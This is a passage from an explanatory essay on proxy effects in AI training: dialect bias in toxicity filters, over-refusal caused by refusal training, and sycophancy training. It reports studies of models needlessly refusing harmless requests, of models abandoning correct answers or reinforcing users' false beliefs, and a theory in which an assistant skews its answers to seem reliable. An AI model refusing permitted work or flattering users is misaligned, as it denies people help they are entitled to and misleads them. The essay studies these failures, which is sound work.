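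3. A second predictor does the same, but also receives the tweet's group, such as its estimated dialect.

The two predictors each try to be as accurate as possible. The generator minimizes

L₁ + R + λ × max(0, L₁ − L₂)

where L₁ and L₂ are the errors of the first and second predictors, and R keeps the selection short and in connected stretches. The last term is a penalty that applies whenever knowing the dialect helps. The generator therefore looks for words that mean the same thing for the label in every dialect.

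Suppose a tweet's only selected word is a swear word. Among training tweets that contain it, 90% of those in white-aligned English and 50% of those in AAE are toxic, and the two dialects are equally common. The first predictor can only estimate 70% for every tweet, which gives an average error (cross-entropy) of 0.61. The second predictor estimates 90% or 50% depending on the dialect, and its average error is 0.51. Chuang and colleagues set λ at 10, so the difference of 0.10 adds a penalty of about 1.0 for choosing this word. Choosing a threat that is toxic 90% of the time in both dialects adds no penalty.

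The finished filter uses only the generator and the first predictor, which makes this another disparate learning process.

The researchers trained one version with dialects as the groups and another with groups based on identity words and swear words. They also tried deleting the listed words from every tweet. The first three columns of figures show false-positive rates. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a filter flags harmless tweets or misses toxic ones.

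| Filter | Harmless identity mentions | Harmless swearing | AAE | F1 on AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.4% | 63.4% | 16.9% | 95.9 |
| Listed words deleted | 18.3% | 61.7% | 18.7% | 95.1 |
| Invariant across word groups | 3.4% | 61.1% | 19.6% | 95.0 |
| Invariant across dialects | 3.4% | 57.9% | 14.0% | 93.1 |

Deleting the words more than doubled false positives on identity mentions, probably because no list covers every word with the same association. The version trained on word groups more than halved that rate but flagged more harmless African American English. So correcting for one group can make the filter harsher toward a group the correction leaves out.

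### What happens to abuse in the dialect

A filter that must flag less harmless speech can do so by becoming lenient toward a proxy. Suppose a platform receives 100 posts that contain the same slur, and its filter can't tell friendly uses from attacks:

| Posts | Friendly | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| With AAE markers | 45 | 10 |
| Without AAE markers | 15 | 30 |

The filter at first removes all 100 posts. The platform wrongly removes 25% of harmless posts by other users and now requires the same rate for friendly uses of the slur, so it must let through 45 of the 60 friendly posts. If it chose posts at random, it would have to let through 75, including 30 attacks. Letting through the posts with AAE markers meets the target with only 10 attacks, so it is the better rule. But those 10 attackers receive a proxy bonus, and the 15 friendly users who wrote without markers still have their posts removed.

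Leniency toward a dialect does not always produce this bonus. If a filter mistakenly adds the same number of points to every AAE post's toxicity score, subtracting those points makes it judge both dialects by one standard. The bonus arises when the correction subtracts more than the filter added, or when the errors come from something else that the text does not show.

Neither Xia and colleagues nor Chuang and colleagues required equal error rates, but both chose among versions of their models by looking for a low false-positive rate, which puts similar pressure on the filter. Chuang and colleagues do not report how much abuse their filters missed, but their figures allow an estimate. On AAE tweets, the dialect version had fewer false positives but a lower F1 score, which is possible only if it missed more tweets labeled toxic. By that estimate, it missed about five to seven more of every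 100 toxic AAE tweets and wrongly flagged about three fewer of every 100 harmless ones. F1 fell by 2.8 points on AAE tweets but only 0.7 points on the whole test set.

The corrected filter appears to give abusive tweets in AAE a proxy bonus. One tweet it wrongly passed is about beating an ex, and the generator selected the word "beat" but left out the insult. However, crowdworkers tend to overrate the toxicity of AAE, so the filter may have been right to pass some of the tweets counted as misses. Distinguishing real misses from labeling errors would require new labels from people who know the dialect and the context.

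Neither study measured the other possible harm, to Black users who write without AAE markers. Xia and colleagues counted a tweet as AAE only if the dialect detector's confidence was at least 80%, and Chuang and colleagues also relied on a detector. Neither study compared Black and white authors who write similarly. The survey tweets that Sap and colleagues used could be used for this comparison because they include each author's stated race.

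### Language models as moderators

Platforms are now replacing these filters with language models that apply a written policy. Chance and Chang (2026) report in *Policy Over Purpose* that Perspective API is being retired. They tested whether eight possible successors could tell if each slur in the 300 posts was reclaimed or derogatory. Four of the models were general-purpose, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and four were built for moderation. Their agreement with the majority of annotators ranged from slightly below chance to 0.30, where 1 is perfect. A model that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that, and only when the prompt included definitions.

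The models and annotators disagree partly because the annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the community, but the basic prompt didn't give the models this context. The models are also at least two years old, so current ones may do better.

One result comes close to directly measuring a proxy bonus. Google's ShieldGemma estimates the probability that a post violates a written policy. When Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, the estimate fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses of slurs and 0.06 for derogatory uses. The model did better at the task overall because it had been flagging too many reclaimed posts, but people using the slurs as insults also benefited from an exception meant for others. The pressure came from an instruction, without retraining.

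In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested filters that screen requests to image generators, using a language model to translate 4,616 prompts into five dialects. One open-source filter flagged 32.4% of harmless prompts in African American English, compared with 15.6% of the standard English originals. Random typos that changed the text by a similar amount had almost no effect, so unusual spelling alone does not explain the difference. The filter did not flag Indian English more often than standard English, and it flagged Jamaican English less often.

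OpenAI's moderation service erred in the other direction, catching 30.0% of toxic prompts in standard English and 3.1 percentage points fewer in African American English (AAE). The study doesn't link this gap to a fairness correction. Leniency toward abuse in a dialect therefore isn't enough to show that a fairness target caused it. Comparing the same filter before and after the correction gives better evidence.

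Kim and colleagues also retrained an open-source filter. When it was trained only on standard English, its false-positive rates on the five dialects differed from its rate on standard English by an average of 11.5 points. When the same amount of data was divided equally among standard English and the dialects, the difference disappeared and the filter did not miss more toxic prompts. Training data that was only 1% dialect nearly eliminated the difference.

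The correction avoided a trade-off because no relevant information was hidden from the filter. Each translated prompt described the same image as the original, so the filter only had to learn the dialect. More training examples can't avoid the trade-off for reclaimed slurs, because identical posts can deserve different decisions.

### Dialect prejudice after overt bias is trained away

Developers also train chatbots to avoid racist statements, but this can leave a prejudice against dialect in place. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Hofmann and coauthors, in which language models described Black people comparatively positively when a prompt stated their race but negatively when it only contained text in AAE. The contrast was especially large in newer models trained on human feedback, such as GPT-4.

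Training that penalized open racism may have pushed the prejudice onto dialect, which would fit the pattern. But the prejudice against dialect may equally have been there from the start, and training may have removed only the part that human raters could easily recognize. To tell these apart, researchers would have to measure prejudice against AAE in the same model before and after its training on human feedback.

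Developers use toxicity filters to clean the text from which language models learn, and *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) warns that these filters disproportionately discard text by or about minorities. Haq and Saldías cite Deas and coauthors, who found that African American English (AAE) makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training sets. They also cite Mire and coauthors, who found that *reward models*, which score a chatbot's answers during training, often prefer standard English to AAE.

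Safety training does not make every difference between dialects worse. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared the ordinary version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with one whose safeguards had been removed. The version without safeguards simplified its answers to African American English (AAE) questions even more, raising their readability score by 11%, though this score measures style rather than prejudice.

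Haq and Saldías found that telling two newer open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, that the user was Black made them refuse more requests. Phrasing the instruction in AAE brought refusals close to zero, but the answers on sensitive topics were more negative in tone. The researchers wrote the dialect instructions with a language model's help and used one fixed wording per dialect, so the effect may depend partly on that wording. If it holds more widely, a user's stated race and dialect can shift a model's behavior in opposite directions, and a test that only mentions race would miss the effect of dialect.

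## Refusal training when the user's intent cannot be seen

Developers train chatbots to decline requests for help with things like fraud or violence. Because a chatbot usually can't tell what a user plans to do with an answer, it sometimes declines requests from people who mean no harm, which researchers call *over-refusal*.

Over-refusal looks like a proxy penalty, with intent as the hidden variable and alarming words as the proxy. It could also have a simpler cause. If most training examples that mention weapons are harmful, a model may learn to refuse every question about weapons, even when the wording makes a harmless purpose obvious. Two studies from March 2026 offer evidence on both explanations.

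### How refusal training works

Developers take a model that can already follow instructions and train it further on two kinds of examples. They pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. Training then adjusts the model to minimize

α × (loss on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests)

The loss on one example is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the response in the training data. The loss is 2.3 if the model gives the correct refusal a probability of 10%, and 0.1 if it gives it 90%. The developer chooses α, a number from 0 to 1. Raising α increases the penalty for a missed refusal relative to a needless one. At α = 1, the harmless examples don't affect the loss, so a model can minimize it by refusing everything.

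The labels "harmful" and "harmless" usually reflect somebody's reading of the request, since nobody knows what its sender went on to do.

### When wording stands in for intent

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about mixing household cleaners, and 10 of them want to hurt somebody. They phrase the question in two ways:

| Question | Harmless users | Users who intend harm | Share who intend harm |
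|---|---|---|---|
| What should I never mix with bleach? | 898 | 2 | 0.2% |
| What makes a poisonous gas with bleach? | 92 | 8 | 8% |

Let q be the probability that a person who uses a given wording intends harm. Answering a harmless user does b units of good, and answering a harmful one does m units of damage. Answering is worthwhile on average when (1 − q)b ≥ qm, which is the same as

q ≤ b/(b + m)

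If m is 10 times b, the cutoff is about 9%, and the chatbot should answer both questions. If m is 20 times b, the cutoff falls to about 5%, and it should refuse the question about poisonous gas, which leaves 92 harmless people without an answer. One of them might be a parent who has just smelled fumes, while another parent with the same worry gets help because they asked what not to mix.

A developer can get the same refusals without setting m directly, by requiring the model to answer no more than 5 of the 10 harmful users. A real chatbot can also give safety advice and leave out instructions, so some developers train it on the safety of its answer instead of the apparent purpose of the request.

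### Refusal triggers

Most of the wording in a harmful request may be harmless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants help making a video in which actors pose as real customers. Asking for help, making a video and promoting a product are all harmless, but a model that learns to refuse the whole request may start to refuse these parts too. The paper calls these harmless parts *refusal triggers*.

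To test this, they had the language model GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful training request and keep the rest. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally. They kept a remainder only if GPT-4o was willing to answer it. They also made looser versions that dropped some of the details. They then measured how often an uncensored version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, refused these harmless requests:

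| Requests | Before refusal training | Trained on harmful data only | Trained with ordinary harmless data as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless remainders | 3.63% | 100% | 71.37% |
| Looser versions | 2.01% | 96.39% | 45.38% |

The 100% figure is weak evidence for refusal triggers, because nothing in that training discouraged the model from refusing everything. The last column is more informative, because training with α at 0.2 encouraged the model to answer harmless requests. The model still refused most of the remainders, but it refused fewer of the looser versions, which had less in common with the harmful requests.

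Xue and colleagues also examined Llama 2, an older Meta model, after similar training. They compared its internal representations of ordinary chatbot requests with those of the triggers. The requests it refused were closer to the triggers than the requests it answered.

### Matched harmless examples

The ordinary harmless data came from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 of these examples with 248 *matched examples*, which paired the harmless remainders with helpful answers. The table gives the results for the uncensored Llama 3. The researchers used the hardest subset of OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

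| Test | Before refusal training | With 22,000 generic examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests refused** | | | |
| Grade-school math problems | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Ordinary chatbot requests | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| **Harmful requests answered** | | | |
| SORRY-Bench | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |
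| JailbreakBench | 80% | 0% | 3% |
| HEx-PHI | 84.55% | 0% | 2.12% |

The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal, but the model answered nearly six times as many harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. A similar-sized model, Qwen 2.5 7B, showed the same trade-off. Its refusal rate on math problems fell from 30.4% to zero, and the share of SORRY-Bench requests it answered rose from 0.45% to 4.85%.

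The trade-off also depended on how close the match was. When Xue and colleagues trained Llama 3 on looser rewordings of the remainders, it refused 55% to 60% of ordinary chatbot requests but answered only about 4% of the SORRY-Bench requests.

Neither hidden intent nor refusal triggers explain the math refusals well. Xue and colleagues point out that words such as "drop" and "execute" can sound dangerous but have ordinary meanings in programming. That might explain the refusals of database queries, but grade-school math problems contain few such words.

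The training method probably matters more for the math problems. The results above come from training the model to imitate written refusals. When trained instead with reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own responses and a rule scores them, the model refused no math problems, even with the generic data. It still refused 98.48% of the hard OR-Bench requests. Matched examples lowered that figure to 57.09%, while the share of SORRY-Bench requests that the model answered rose from 8.22% to 25.33%.

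Changing the training method therefore removed the math refusals, but the model still failed to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous. Even before refusal training, it 
refused the two kinds at similar rates (17% of the hard OR-Bench requests, which only sound dangerous, and 14% to 20% of the harmful ones).

These experiments used small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". A vague reply to a harmful request therefore counted as an answer, and a useful reply that included an apology could count as a refusal. GPT-4o may have left some harmful content in the remainders or removed too much context.

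### How one refusal spreads to other prompts

The other March 2026 study explains over-refusal through the effect of each training step. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, give the everyday example "How to kill a python process", which is a question about stopping a computer program. They ask how much a step that teaches the model to refuse a toxic prompt, x, also changes its response to another prompt, x′. For a small step of size η, the answer is approximately

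change in log p(refusal | x′) ≈ η × ∇log p(refusal | x′) · ∇log p(refusal | x)

Each gradient, ∇, lists how strongly every parameter affects the probability of refusing that prompt. The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If the same parameter changes make refusal more likely on both prompts, teaching the model to refuse one makes it more likely to refuse the other.

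A very simple model shows how this works. Suppose it gives each phrase a weight and adds up the weights to get a refusal score:

| Prompt | Phrases shared with the toxic prompt | Rise in score after one step |
|---|---|---|
| How do I / kill / my neighbor | All three | 3 |
| How do I / kill / a Python process | How do I, kill | 2 |
| How do I / bake / bread | How do I | 1 |

Training on the first prompt raises the weight of each of its phrases by 1. Training the model to answer the bread question would lower the weight on "how do I" but leave "kill" unchanged. Training it to answer the Python question would lower both, so the refusal would depend mainly on "my neighbor". This may be one reason a few matched examples did more than thousands of generic ones in the experiments by Xue and colleagues.

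Lu and colleagues measured a version of this similarity in real models, using 25 toxic prompts, 25 harmless prompts that sounded toxic and 25 ordinary ones. The toxic prompts and the harmless ones that sounded toxic were very similar before refusal training and stayed so throughout.

The researchers trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models then handled more than 90% of toxic prompts safely, but the training also raised the refusal rate for prompts that only sounded toxic to above 20%. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing an ordinary prompt, such as a question about how hurricanes form, reached about 10% during training before the model's actual answers showed any obvious problem.

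Lu and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to add 250 toxic-sounding prompts, with helpful answers, to the training data. The other was *contrastive refinement*, an extra stage before refusal training that pushes the model's internal representations of toxic and toxic-sounding prompts apart. The table shows how many harmless OR-Bench prompts each model answered:

| Model | Standard refusal training | With 250 toxic-sounding prompts added | With contrastive refinement |
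|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 59% | 85% |

Adding the prompts helped only modestly. Even on the added prompts themselves, the models' answer rates rose by just 2 to 8 percentage points. Two differences may explain why matched examples had a large effect in the study by Xue and colleagues. Their 248 examples made up all of the harmless data, while these 250 prompts made up only about 1% of the training examples. Xue and colleagues also built their examples from the same harmful requests that the model was learning to refuse.

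Contrastive refinement worked better. The share of toxic prompts that the models handled safely rose from 72% to 81% in the smallest model and fell by only 1 or 2 points in the others. The models did slightly worse on most tests of general knowledge. This study also tested small models and counted refusals with a word filter.

The success of contrastive refinement suggests that these models had enough information to recognize many of the harmless prompts. The words "Python process" make the purpose of the question clear, so a model that refuses to answer has misread the text. But training cannot teach a model to distinguish harmless from harmful users who ask the bleach questions, because both type identical words.

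### Over-refusal in 2026 frontier models

The most capable models now rarely refuse plainly harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 compares five of the company's models on sensitive requests in seven languages. It tests each model through the developer API, with no added instructions, and in the Claude.ai app, which adds safety instructions.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, app | Harmful requests handled safely, API | Harmful requests handled safely, app |
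|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.03% | Not offered | 97.09% | Not offered |

For every model in the app, the added instructions improved safety and increased over-refusal. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many requests are harmful. If 99% of sensitive requests to Fable 5.1 were harmless, then in 10,000 such requests the instructions would cause about 34 needless refusals and prevent about 5 harmful responses. They would be worthwhile if a harmful response did at least seven times as much damage as a needless refusal.

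The low refusal rates come from tests with clearly harmless requests, so they don't show how often the models refuse ambiguous ones. Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped too soon in longer conversations, before it had established the user's intent. On single harmful requests, it scored lower than Opus 5, mostly because of questions about illegal drugs. It tended to decline the explicit request and then add practical details about reducing the danger. Anthropic deliberately graded strictly and counted many of these responses as failures, although the details could protect someone who was going to take the drug anyway.

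New models sometimes improve on one side of the trade-off but get worse on the other. In coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Other models improve on both sides. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and was more helpful on legitimate ones. In OpenAI's tests, Astra also did better than earlier models on conversations in which no single message reveals a harmful purpose but the conversation as a whole may. A separate system can give Astra warning signs from a user's other conversations, and this added context makes the user's intent less hidden.

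Refusal rates can be much higher when a company puts separate safety filters around a model. Claude Fable 5 launched with filters that could hand a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of tasks in tests by Artificial Analysis, mostly on science questions. Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic made the filters more precise for Fable 5.1 but expected them to keep blocking some harmless requests out of caution, though vetted users can get access with looser safeguards. The filters use a question's topic as a proxy for the user's intent, which penalizes biologists and security researchers.

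Companies also base refusals on facts about the user. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra can be more cautious with users whom the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, over a wider range of requests that could serve good or bad purposes. In November 2026, OpenAI also tightened its limits on teenagers' questions about firearms. *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (Chen, 2026) reports that the limits apply even when a question "appears harmless". A teenager with an innocent question may therefore get less help than an adult asking the same thing. OpenAI chose these rules, so they are not evidence that training leads a model to use such facts as proxies for intent by itself.

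### How far the comparison with hiring holds

Refusal training can meet all three conditions for the proxy pattern. The uncensored Llama 3 answered at least 80% of harmful requests before training, so meeting the target required a change. The model can't observe intent directly, but wording partly reveals it. Raising the damage m in the formula for the bleach questions gives the proxy more influence over the decision, much as raising λ did in the hiring formula.

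The firm with 100 applicants, however, needed hair length to meet its quota even though it knew exactly who had experience. Refusal training imposes no such quota or parity between groups, and its loss scores each request separately. So if every request made its sender's purpose clear, a perfect model could refuse all the harmful ones and answer all the harmless ones.

Intent also bears directly on whether the chatbot should answer, whereas hair length had nothing to do with the job. If 8% of the people who use a wording have harmful reasons, the wording is evidence about the likely results of answering. Refusing may be the best decision available, but it is still a loss to the other 92%.

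Ordinary overgeneralization can explain much of the over-refusal in both March 2026 studies. It accounts for the refusal of questions like the one about Python and explains the math refusals better than hidden intent does. Kim and colleagues likewise corrected their image-request filter's dialect errors by training it on examples of each dialect.

Hidden intent more plausibly explains refusals of requests that really are ambiguous. The rise in harmful answers after training on matched examples fits this account, because a model that can't read intent has to answer some harmful requests to answer more harmless ones. But a small model trained on only 248 harmless examples might show the same rise because it hasn't learned to use all the information in the text.

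### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Xue and colleagues compared α = 1 with α = 0.2, but the higher setting both increased the pressure to refuse and removed the influence of the harmless data, so the comparison can't show whether hidden intent or skewed data causes over-refusal. A better experiment would give every model the same large set of matched examples and change only α. If hidden intent is the cause, a higher α should increase refusals of ambiguous requests and have little effect on plainly harmless ones. If skewed data is the cause, adding more matched examples should eliminate over-refusal at any moderate α, with no increase in harmful answers.

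The experiment would need identically worded requests from people with different purposes, and reliable records of those purposes. Existing benchmarks mostly score harmlessness from the text, so they favor cases where the text is enough to determine it.

Researchers could then give the model verified information about each user's purpose and leave the request unchanged. A model that used alarming words as evidence of intent should now give them much less weight, while one that had learned to refuse requests containing them would keep refusing even when the information showed that the user meant no harm.

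A further check could use a phrase that carries no information about intent. Suppose harmless and harmful users say "can you help me" equally often, but in the training data the phrase appears only in harmful requests. If the model refuses more often when a request includes the phrase, the cause is the skewed data, and adding harmless examples with the phrase should remove the effect without making the model answer more harmful requests.

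## Training against sycophancy when the model cannot tell who is right

A chatbot that has answered a question correctly may give up its answer as soon as the user objects. This is one form of *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with a view because the user holds it, whatever the evidence. Developers train models to be less sycophantic. But users who object are sometimes right, so a useful chatbot should also change its answer when the user or a source gives it good reason to (*warranted updating*).

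The text of a conversation often doesn't show whether a user has good grounds for disagreeing, just as it often doesn't show the user's intent. A user who has just checked a textbook and one who is guessing can both write "I don't think that's right." A model trained to yield less may come to treat disagreement itself as a proxy for unjustified pressure, and then keep its wrong answers when users try to correct them.

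### How preference training rewards agreement

Developers train chatbots partly on people's preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A common version assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

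Suppose raters choose the answer that agrees with the user 60% of the time when the two are otherwise equal. The reward model then adds ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, for agreement. If raters can rarely check facts and choose the accurate answer only 55% of the time, accuracy adds about 0.20 points. So a wrong answer that agrees with the user outscores a right one that disagrees. A chatbot that maximizes the score will agree every time, even though raters only slightly preferred agreement.

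Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, cite research showing that raters tend to prefer agreement and that models trained on users' reactions learn to exploit this preference. In a well-known case from April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI, which had used signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, withdrew the update and wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

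Training for a friendly tone can have a similar effect. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* reports that models trained to be warmer were about 40% more likely than the originals to reinforce users' false beliefs, especially when users expressed sadness.

### Sycophancy without a reward for agreement

Cheng and Reshidi also show mathematically that sycophancy can arise when nobody rewards agreement. In their model, a company advertises an assistant as highly reliable, but it is less reliable on the user's topic. The company chooses how the assistant turns its estimates into answers, and wants the user to believe the advertised reliability applies to that topic.

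A reliable source depends less on prior expectations, so its answers tend to be further from them. A less reliable assistant can imitate it by exaggerating how far its estimate is from what the user expects. In the paper's numerical example, an assistant whose honest estimate is 10 units from the user's expectation reports one about 18 units away if the user never checks, and about 12 units away if the user checks a quarter of all answers regardless of content.

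The result changes when users check surprising answers more often. Checks hurt the weaker assistant because its answers tend to be farther from the truth, so the company gains by moving answers toward what the user expects. In the same example, if the chance of a check rises from zero for an unsurprising answer to about a quarter for a very surprising one, the best policy shifts about 85% of answers toward the user's view.

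This is a theory about what would benefit a company, with no data on how any chatbot became sycophantic. If it is right, removing the bias toward agreement from raters' feedback would leave one cause of sycophancy in place.

### How much a user's opinion should count

Suppose a question has four options, and a model gives option A a 60% probability of being right and option B 20%. The user says, "I think it's B." Let r be the probability that such a user picks the right option, and assume that wrong picks fall equally on the other three. If the user's errors are independent of the model's, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of B against A by

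r ÷ ((1 − r)/3) = 3r/(1 − r)

| User's accuracy, r | Multiplier | New odds of B against A | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | B ruled out | A |
| 25% (pure guessing) | 1 | 1 to 3 | A |
| 50% | 3 | 1 to 1 | Tie |
| 80% | 12 | 4 to 1 | B |

The model should switch answers for a careful user who is right 80% of the time and keep A for one who is guessing. If both write the same sentence, it must treat them alike. Suppose 40% of users are careful and 60% are guessing. Their average accuracy is 47%, so the multiplier is about 2.7 and A remains slightly more likely. The model should therefore keep A, and careful users receive a proxy penalty because their corrections look like guesses.

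Training data can make this worse by misrepresenting how often users are right. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) pairs each plain question with a version in which the user prefers a wrong answer, and trains the model to respond to both the same way. The user is never right in these pairs (r is zero), so a model that ignored every suggestion would do perfectly.

The opposite imbalance leads models to reward a proxy. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on arithmetic exercises in which users always gave the correct answer and the model confirmed it. These models also learned to confirm wrong answers. In both cases the data are lopsided, as they are for refusal triggers, and adding examples of the missing kind could help, but not when two users write identical words for different reasons.

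### Training models to hold their ground

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured resistance to pressure and openness to evidence separately. They used four small open models and four sets of questions, on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), obscure facts (PopQA), true-or-false claims (EX-FEVER) and math (AQuA). After the model answered, it received one of three replies:

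- If it was right, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?"
- If it was wrong, it received a reference note supporting the right answer.
- In another test of its wrong answers, the same note appeared as the user's own opinion, beginning "I think".

Before any further training, the models averaged these rates across the four sets:

| Model | Right answers abandoned under pressure | Wrong answers corrected, reference note | Wrong answers corrected, user's opinion |
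|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Every model already gave the same facts less weight when they came as the user's opinion.

The researchers then used *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The anti-pressure pairs taught it to keep a right answer when the user pushed back. A joint set added pairs that taught it to correct a wrong answer when it received evidence. These are the changes for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points:

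| Questions | Training | Abandoned under pressure | Corrected, reference note | Corrected, user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Anti-pressure | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Joint | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | Anti-pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| PopQA | Joint | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
| EX-FEVER | Anti-pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| EX-FEVER | Joint | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
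| AQuA | Anti-pressure | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| AQuA | Joint | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

Anti-pressure training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but in 9 of those 12 it also made the model worse at using evidence. In three of the nine, no measure fell by more than 3 points, but other losses were severe, such as the drop of about 50 points on EX-FEVER. The other four combinations all involved Qwen3 8B, which rarely yielded before training and yielded more afterward.

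Among the three models on which anti-pressure training worked, joint training cut trade-offs from 9 of 12 cases to 4. On EX-FEVER, Llama 3.1 kept most of its new resistance to pressure and no longer lost its ability to use evidence. These results suggest that much of the damage came from data in which changing an answer was always a mistake.

However, the joint set for Llama 3.1 also had more than three times as many pairs, so the extra data may have helped in other ways. The evidence was also always true, so a model could have done well by trusting anything that looked like a reference note, without judging whether the note gave a good reason.

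### Accepting a correct hint

In an earlier study, *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models accept a correct answer when the user gives no evidence for it. They took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and added a hint in which the user gave the correct answer but said, "I am not sure". The table shows how often three models accepted the user's answer.

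| Method | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to reason step by step | 75.2% | 60.9% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning against sycophancy | 35.2% | 27.4% | 46.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 47.8% | 35.9% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 72.1% | 64.8% | 79.6% |

Models fine-tuned on artificial examples of disagreeing with users' false claims rejected more than half of the correct hints. Beigi and colleagues did not report how often models without this fine-tuning accept such hints, so it is uncertain how much the fine-tuning reduced acceptance. Step-by-step prompting is the closest comparison, but it can make models more willing to agree.

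SMART, the researchers' own method, trains the model on how it reasons. The program first explores several lines of reasoning for each question, trying more of them where the model is uncertain. Each step earns a reward equal to the fall in uncertainty about the correct answer:

reward for a step = uncertainty before the step − uncertainty after it

Reinforcement learning then favors the steps that made the most progress. On questions containing a user's error, SMART raised Qwen 2.5's accuracy from 11.5% to 50.3%, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 21.6%. The model trained with SMART also accepted more correct hints, so training a model to resist users' false claims need not make it less able to learn from their correct ones.

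Rejecting one of these hints is less clearly an error of judgment. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that whether an update is warranted depends on the support available at the time, not on whether the answer later proves right. An unsure user's bare guess is weak support, so by that standard the test measures how often models benefit from users who happen to be right.

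### One ability or a learned proxy

Shapira and colleagues also offer an explanation of the trade-off that doesn't involve a proxy. Deferring to a user may be one case of a general ability to revise answers given new information. Suppressing deference would then weaken the model's ability to update in other ways, even if it had never learned to distrust disagreement.

One experiment tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly. Each question had an added sentence that endorsed a wrong option. The models followed experts, textbooks and groups of agreeing sources much more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%. When the user and a reliable source backed different wrong options, models that changed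 their answers mostly sided with the source.

The models followed the user's false belief about as often when told that only an independent grader would see the answer, so the prospect of pleasing the user seemed to matter little. Training on approval could still have created the habit.

For their main comparison, the researchers drew half of the questions from those the model had first answered wrongly, and on these the user or the source endorsed the right answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the source's 27%. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%.

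Two system prompts against sycophancy, which mention only the user, lowered the rates of deference to both users and sources. The two drops had a correlation of 0.87 for the four commercial models and 0.90 for two small open models, on which the researchers also tried steering the models' internal activity. The measures that most reduced deference to users also tended to most reduce deference to sources, though the two drops were not necessarily similar in size.

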